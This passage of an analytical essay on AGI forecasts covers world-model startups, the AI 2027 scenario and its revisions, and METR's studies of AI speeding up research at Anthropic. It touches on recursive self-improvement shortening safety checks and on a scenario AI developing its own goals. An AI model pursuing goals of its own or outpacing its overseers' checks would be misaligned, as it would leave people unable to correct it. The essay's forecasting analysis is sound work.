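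AMI is building on JEPA, a design LeCun proposed in 2022. A program that predicts the next frame of a video has to predict every pixel, including the movement of each leaf on a tree. JEPA first turns the video into a shorter description and predicts the next description, so it can ignore details that nobody could predict. Researchers have to design the training to prevent JEPA from giving every video the same description, which would make prediction trivial. In December 2025, LeCun and several future AMI staff published VL-JEPA, a model for images and language with 1.6 billion parameters. It roughly matched the best models with 2 billion and needed 2.85 times fewer decoding operations. The saving is useful, but it doesn't show that JEPA can do anything language models can't.

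LeCun still described language models as a dead end in July 2026, as Dina reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). AMI has given no date for its first world model. In September one of its vice-presidents said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss products, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun's only prediction with a deadline dates from January 2025, when he said that within five years nobody in their right mind would use current kinds of language model as the central part of an AI system. That prediction comes due in January 2030 and concerns the method, not the arrival of general AI.

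World Labs, founded by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, raised a similar amount and has released more. Its *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that produces up to a minute of video from a few pictures and can reconstruct real places in three dimensions. Atlas is a kind of transformer, and the company says the model improves with more computation. World models may therefore be another use for scaling rather than an alternative to it. LeBrun predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, which is a reason to check what each one means by the term.

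Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The company said that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. By April 2025 it had raised $3 billion and was valued at $32 billion, but it had released no model or research paper by the end of that year. In November 2025, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a system that learns as well as a person, and then becomes superhuman, was 5 to 20 years away. He also said that he might release something earlier after all, so that people could see what powerful AI was like.

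A much smaller company, Keen Technologies, started with $20 million in 2022. Its founder, the game programmer John Carmack, works with Richard Sutton on systems that learn from experience. Carmack has suggested 2030 as a reasonable target for a convincing prototype of general AI. In 2025 he demonstrated a robot that learned Atari games by watching a screen and moving a physical joystick.

The money mostly buys researchers, computation and time. If a company with $1.03 billion spent $100 million a year on staff and the same on computing, it could last about five years without income. A single $500 million training run would cut that to less than three. A research-first company can therefore fund a long period of research or a large experiment, but it would need to raise more money to do both. AMI's first funding round was about two and a half times what Japan spent on the Fifth Generation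 project over eleven years, before adjusting for inflation.

Investors can commit such sums without expecting the ideas to work. AMI was valued at about $4.5 billion, including the new money. Ignoring later share issues and the time value of money, investors would break even with a 1% chance that it became worth $450 billion and a 99% chance that it became worth nothing. They can also sell to other investors long before anyone knows whether the idea was right. For the field, these bets provide some of the variety that Kitcher recommends, and they would be worth having even if most of them failed.

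## 2025–2026: forecasts of automated AI research and their revisions

Investors in these start-ups are paying people to look for missing ideas, while the largest AI companies increasingly expect AI to find them. If AI systems could do AI research, they might do most of the work left before general AI, whatever that work turns out to be. Yudkowsky's seed AI also relied on AI improving itself, but in 2000 no program could help much with its own development. Language models now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

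### How the loop would work

1. A company uses its best model to write code, run experiments and suggest ideas.
2. Its researchers find better training methods sooner.
3. They use those methods to train the next model, which is better at research.
4. The company gives the new model a larger share of the work, and the cycle starts again.

Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that each cycle also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next one.

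Whether the loop speeds up depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its software, and can then run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. If each doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last, the next one takes 9 months and the one after that takes less than 7. If each requires three times as much, the next one takes 18 months and the loop slows down.

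This example leaves out the computation that researchers need for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, doubling only the number of researchers makes progress 1.46 times as fast. The doubling that needed 1.5 times as much research would then take a little over 12 months, so the loop would no longer speed up. Forethought, a research organisation that has studied the loop, treats the fixed supply of computation and the months it can take to train a new model as the two main obstacles. It considers both surmountable, though neither would disappear, because better algorithms have historically reduced the computation that experiments and training runs need.

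For the same reasons, a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity speeds up overall progress by much less than 1.7 times. Labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms are only one source of better models. The others are larger training runs and more data, which faster researchers do little to increase. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of progress to algorithms. The table uses 70% and Tadepalli's exponent for labour, and holds computation fixed.

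| Gain in staff productivity | Gain in algorithmic progress | Gain in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 1.3 times | 1.2 times |
| 3.5 times | 2.0 times | 1.7 times |
| 5 times | 2.4 times | 2.0 times |
| 12 times | 3.9 times | 3.0 times |

The gain is smaller still if AI speeds up only part of the staff's work. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that when engineers work 1.6 times as fast, overall progress is only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast.

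Estimates of the productivity gain needed to double the overall rate of progress vary widely. Anthropic wrote that it would take about ten times the gain it observed, or roughly 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the requirement at about fivefold, and reports that the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. Under the assumptions in the table, a 40-fold gain would make progress more than five times as fast, so Anthropic must have assumed much tighter bottlenecks.

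### *AI 2027* and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which AI automates AI research. A fictional company develops a superhuman coder in March 2027, meaning an AI that does the programming for AI research as well as the best human engineer, but faster, and cheaply enough to run many copies. The company develops a superhuman AI researcher that August and superintelligence by the end of the year.

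These dates were earlier than the authors' own medians. Kokotajlo's was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland expected a superhuman coder in 2030. They had written the story by repeatedly asking what was most likely to happen next, which tends to give dates that are too early. If each of ten consecutive steps has a 75% chance of taking two months and a 25% chance of taking eight, a story in which every step takes its most likely time lasts 20 months, but the average total is 35 months, and the chance that no step runs late is under 6%.

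The story's details are even less certain than its dates. On the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AI develops in the story. The whole plot, however convincing it seems, is far less likely than any single part of it.

The project also published a numerical model, which drew the best criticism. The model projected METR's time horizon forward, and in one version each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the last. In June 2025 titotal, the critic who later helped to correct the LEAP survey, pointed out that such a curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take 45 months in total.

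The model's forecast dates then depend mostly on its assumption about acceleration and little on the AI's starting ability. An AI that can do 15-minute tasks reaches tasks of 10,000 minutes, about a working month, after 28 months. One that can only do 15-millisecond tasks, which are 60,000 times shorter, reaches them after 42 months.

Some acceleration is reasonable to expect. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, so an AI might need fewer new skills for each successive doubling of task length. But nobody had measured the size of this effect, and the AI Futures Project later called disagreement about it a huge weakness of forecasts based on the time horizon.

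### Checking the scenario against 2025

The scenario was detailed enough to check against events. An early outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that nearly everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, and described progress as one month behind. The scenario was five months old in August, so a one-month delay meant that events had moved at about five-sixths of the predicted pace. The reviewer acknowledged that these were the easiest predictions to verify.

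In February 2026 the project graded its own predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at about 65% of the expected pace. At that rate from publication onward, the superhuman coder would arrive in early 2028 instead of March 2027.

The 65% was an average of very different measures. In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, a critic noted that, by the project's own estimate, AI was speeding up research by only 17% of the predicted amount. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised the average. The objection was strong because the scenario depends on faster research. One of the scenario's defenders replied that AI companies' revenue had risen from 80% of the predicted level to above the forecast.

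By November 2025 Kokotajlo had already moved his forecast for general AI to "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The project released a new model the next month that forecast full automation of coding about three years later than the old one. The change was smaller than some commentators suggested. They treated it as a retreat from a prediction that general AI would arrive in 2027, but 2027 was not Kokotajlo's median at publication.

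### Can language models start the loop?

The scenario assumes that language models can become good researchers. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski, who had both worked on mathematical theory at MIRI, argued about this in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025). Demski gave about a 50% chance of a rapidly self-improving general intelligence by 2029. Benson-Tilsen thought that general AI within ten years was far from certain, and that people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe were neglecting work that would produce results later.

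Benson-Tilsen tried to write out the reasoning behind confident early dates. According to that reasoning, AI keeps succeeding at new kinds of task, and although it does badly on truly original ones, current research will soon fix this because the list of successes keeps growing. He asked what justified the last step. He argued that a powerful mind needs many algorithmic ideas, and that evolution found these through an enormous search while people have found only a few. He contrasted a child, who works out what a chair is before learning the word, with a language model, which starts from other people's words.

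Demski first argued that GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023, and that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not be odd, because the models learned from text that people had written. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

His second argument was better. Developers had already changed their methods twice to get past such a ceiling:

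| Training method | What limits the model |
|---|---|
| Predicting text | What people can write in large quantities |
| Learning from people's ratings | What people can recognise as a better answer |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | Which problems a computer can mark, and how far the skill carries over to others |

Another participant compared this to whack-a-mole, because Demski could name a fix for each weakness but there would always be another that nobody had thought of. Demski answered that researchers who fail to improve a model can try again. He also argued that they do not have to fix everything, because if models become good enough at AI research, they can help fix the remaining weaknesses.

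The case for the loop depends mainly on this second answer, because it means that a language model's failures at tasks such as controlling a robot are weak evidence of when the loop will start. The answer is also a reason to be careful with evidence from ordinary benchmarks, most of which do not test research.

They agreed that language models needed far more data than people do. Demski did not think this was a fundamental problem, and cited a competition in which modified transformers roughly matched GPT-2 after training on about as much text as a person learns from. GPT-2 was a weak model, so this is only weak evidence for his view.

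Events have done more to weaken another of the doubts. Demski had found that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, it usually gave a plausible argument containing a basic error, and that newer versions only made the error harder to spot. By late 2026, AI was producing proofs of major theorems that computers could check. But mathematics is unusually easy to check, so Benson-Tilsen can still argue that this success doesn't show the broader originality he had in mind.

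Demski said that he expected superintelligence in decades after talking to Benson-Tilsen, and in less than ten years after talking to Kokotajlo. If other forecasters are influenced in the same way, agreement on a date among ten people who know each other is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten who worked it out separately.

### Developers who felt faster

Knowing whether the loop has started requires measuring how much AI speeds up research. The easiest method is to ask the people doing the work, but in 2025 METR showed that their answers can be badly wrong. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from large open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks that they needed to do anyway. They estimated how long each task would take, and METR then randomly allowed or barred AI on it. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains that the programmers made these estimates before they knew which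 tasks would allow AI, so a habit of underestimating could not favour either group of tasks.

| Source | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

These figures come from the paper's abstract, which is reprinted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. On a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the programmers thought they had taken 80 minutes with it but had actually taken 119. They had an average of five years' experience on their projects and used AI tools from early 2025. The trial is therefore limited evidence about beginners or later models, but it is good evidence that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds up or slows down their work.

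In a follow-up, programmers worked about 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, the opposite of the earlier result. METR thinks this is probably too low. Some programmers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half of their tasks without AI, and those who did take part left out tasks they expected AI to help with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. If AI halves the time for five of a programmer's ten one-hour tasks and does nothing for the others, the true speed-up is 1.33, but the trial will measure 1.09 if she leaves out four of the five tasks that AI helps with. By February 2026 METR considered it likely that newer tools were speeding programmers up, but no longer trusted the method to show by how much.

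People can also mean different things by productivity. A researcher might use AI to make 20 extra charts in an hour instead of a day, but if she needed only one of them, most of the saving isn't real. METR therefore asked about speed and value separately in a 2026 survey. In May 2026 it also criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in a risk report, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse and earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately.

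### The August 2026 update

The AI Futures Project nevertheless made such estimates its main input in August 2026, because it could not decide what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. It now forecast the arrival of the "automated coder", an AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder.

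The simplest version of the method uses three of Kokotajlo's estimates: AI was making programmers at leading companies twice as fast, the gain above 1 was doubling every five months, and an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speedup. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive around May 2028.

The forecast date is very sensitive to the inputs. Kokotajlo took the 1.04 from METR's follow-up as a lower bound on the current speed-up, and starting there moves the date to 2030. The speed-up reported in Anthropic's staff surveys had risen from 1.25 to 4 times in seven months. The gain above 1 had therefore doubled about every two months, a trend that would bring the date forward to spring 2027. He reasoned that staff probably exaggerate, but that a constant exaggeration would not make the trend look steeper. This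 is correct, though enthusiasm for a new model could easily make the exaggeration grow.

The project also raised its estimate of progress to between 70% and 90% of the scenario's pace. Lifland set his own dates later than the model's to allow for undiscovered mistakes. Brendan Halstead, a third author, reduced the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%. Both corrections were sensible responses to overconfidence, but within three months events seemed to show that they were in the wrong direction.

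### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, four METR researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised by any figure between 1.3 and 3. On Anthropic's version of the capability index described earlier, the increase was 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

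The speed-up is clear only if one counts models that Anthropic had not released. Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably have seen a single jump followed by the old rate of progress.

METR guessed that AI's help with research caused about 80% of the acceleration. Its researchers were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. They did not think that hiring, new data or a single breakthrough could explain why the acceleration had lasted, though any of these might have started it. Tadepalli credits much of the change to computation used for experiments rather than training. Anthropic's staff said that AI still worked mainly as an assistant, though there were signs that it would soon contribute more on its own.

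In informal polls, staff with access to the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence. According to the table above, a 12-fold productivity gain would make overall progress three times as fast. METR's figures imply a speedup of only 1.7 times, which would require a 3.5-fold productivity gain. The staff would therefore have overstated their gain by a factor of about three, unless bottlenecks are tighter than the table assumes.

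The estimate could be too high or too low. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave two reasons it might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may improve fastest, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about this several times during the assessment.

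Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgment about why the pace changed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show rivals how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

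METR takes no payment from AI companies, but the companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR nonetheless published a finding that Anthropic's earlier public report had understated the acceleration, which gives less reason to suspect that this dependence led it to flatter the company.

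### What forecasters had expected

In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 people with experience of AI research or forecasting and 10 superforecasters whether "effective compute" would grow, in some two-year period before 2029, by at least as large a factor as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute accounts for both larger training runs and better algorithms. For example, a model trained with twice the computation and methods that are twice as efficient has four times the effective compute.

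The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster 8%. METR also asked for their forecasts if AI beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median then rose to 18%, and the experts' to 20.5%. The groups disagreed much more about the consequences. For each of four extreme social outcomes, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters gave a chance below 0.5% and the experts gave one above 18%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold acceleration.

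METR's 2026 findings don't settle the forecast, because a twofold pace is too slow, the survey measured from a different starting period, and one company's benchmark scores don't measure effective compute. The event would still happen if the pace relative to 2018–2024 rose steadily from 2 times at the start of 2027 to 4 times at the end of 2028, averaging 3. The median forecasts of 20% and 8% now look somewhat low, but groups of 8 and 10 people are too small for their medians to support any comparison between the groups.

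### The return to 2027

Five days after METR's assessment appeared, the AI Futures Project brought its dates forward sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and put this five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. METR's figures imply roughly the same speedup, since adding 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives 1.72.

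Their main forecast was for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR). A company with an SAR would rather rely on AI alone than have the best human researchers in the world without AI. They also forecast "top-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI), which beats the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. TED-AI is a stricter milestone than general AI, while an SAR might be brilliant at AI research and poor at other jobs. The project's dates are easy to confuse because they refer to several different milestones:

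| Forecast made | Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Lifland | Superhuman coder | Median of 2030, against December 2028 in the project's model |
| August 2026 | Halstead | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | SAR | 50% before 2029 |
| August 2026 | Lifland | SAR | Median of about 2030 |
| November 2026 | All the authors | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
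| November 2026 | All the authors | TED-AI | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the author |

Lifland's median for an SAR therefore moved earlier by about three years in less than three months. For comparison, the median expert forecast for general AI on the LEAP panel that spring was 2050. The November forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If companies or governments do slow it down and no SAR appears in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the forecasts were wrong.

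They used several methods:

| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
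| Use a simple model of the loop by Tom Davidson, assuming that software improvements alone can sustain it | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only those runs of the project's full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

The agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all the methods rely on data about one company over about a year. Several also use either the acceleration that METR estimated or the self-reports that METR distrusts. If the acceleration was partly a one-off gain from a new training method, most of the forecast dates are too early for the same reason.

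Lifland and colleagues disclose a further problem with the last method. In August, even their most aggressive model, which used Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November. Keeping only the runs that match this speed-up assumes that the model is right and something unlikely happened, but the surprise is also evidence that the model is wrong. If a reader had been 80% sure of the model and thought a better one would have given the speed-up a 40% chance, she should now be only 29% sure of the original model. They looked for the fault but reached no firm conclusion. When they also required a 1.2-times speed-up in May, the date moved later.

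At the low end of METR's uncertainty range, progress is 1.3 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, which makes the AI speed-up only about 1.24. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so that result would not have been a surprise.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz put the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought people who changed their minds because of METR should have believed the companies months earlier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the most alarmed forecasters as a small world and quotes a sceptic who complained that METR's report was "missing too much".

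The strongest contrary evidence comes from other companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI, and finds that the tasks it completes reliably are far shorter than benchmark trends suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completed with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than the scenario or METR's trend predicted. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, so his findings and METR's could both be right about different companies. Both could also be right about the same company, since real projects are messier than the well-specified tasks METR assessed.

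### What company leaders predicted

The heads of AI companies see unreleased models, which makes their forecasts worth checking. They also have products and shares to sell.

| Forecaster and date | Statement | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, March 2024 | AI will "probably" be smarter than any single human in 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | AI agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output | Cannot be scored |
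| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | Missed for the software industry as a whole |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | It expects powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Not yet due |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, March 2025 | General AI may begin to emerge over the next five to ten years | Not yet due |
| Altman, October 2025 | OpenAI aims to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Not yet due |

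Musk has kept predicting that AI smarter than any human is about a year away. In January 2026 he said it might arrive by the end of that year and would arrive no later than 2027. Amodei did not specify whose code his forecast covered. AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic by late 2025, but in 2026 Google still said that AI wrote only half of its new code. Amodei's forecast was therefore much too early for the industry, though it fairly described where Anthropic was heading.

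AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Musk's, Altman's and Amodei's statements as misses. Its score of one success in five settled forecasts shouldn't be read as a measure of how accurate AI forecasts are, because the site collects the loudest predictions and ignores probabilities. For example, it counts Altman's "may" as a failed prediction. The one success is Yudkowsky's bet that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025, to which he had given a probability of at least 16%. At 16%, his Brier score is 0.71, which is poor but better than the 0.85 of Paul Christiano, who bet against him and gave a probability of 8%.

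Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 is the boldest that can soon be tested. By powerful AI, Anthropic means systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields and can work on their own for days or weeks. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Redwood Research tries to make the forecast precise enough to test, credits the company for making a prediction, and expects it to prove clearly false by mid-2027. It is unclear how confident Anthropic was. Redwood Research notes that "we expect" suggests a probability above 50%, while Amodei's "could" suggests a lower one.

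Some forecasters outside the laboratories grade their own predictions. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report makes ten predictions for the next 12 months and grades those from the previous year. In 2024 it correctly predicted that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper written by AI, but wrongly expected investment in humanoid robots to tail off. Readers can check these predictions within a year, but they can't check the report's "AGI 2027" in the same way because it has no definition.

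It is hard to separate what company leaders know from what they want others to believe. METR's assessment suggests that they have inside knowledge, because the acceleration was visible in Anthropic's unreleased models before outsiders could see it. But Anthropic was also preparing to go public, and investors pay more for a company whose products are improving quickly.

But Anthropic also had reasons to play down its progress. Under its safety policy, it plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 it reported that it had not reached that point. METR saw the internal data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's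 early warning threshold.
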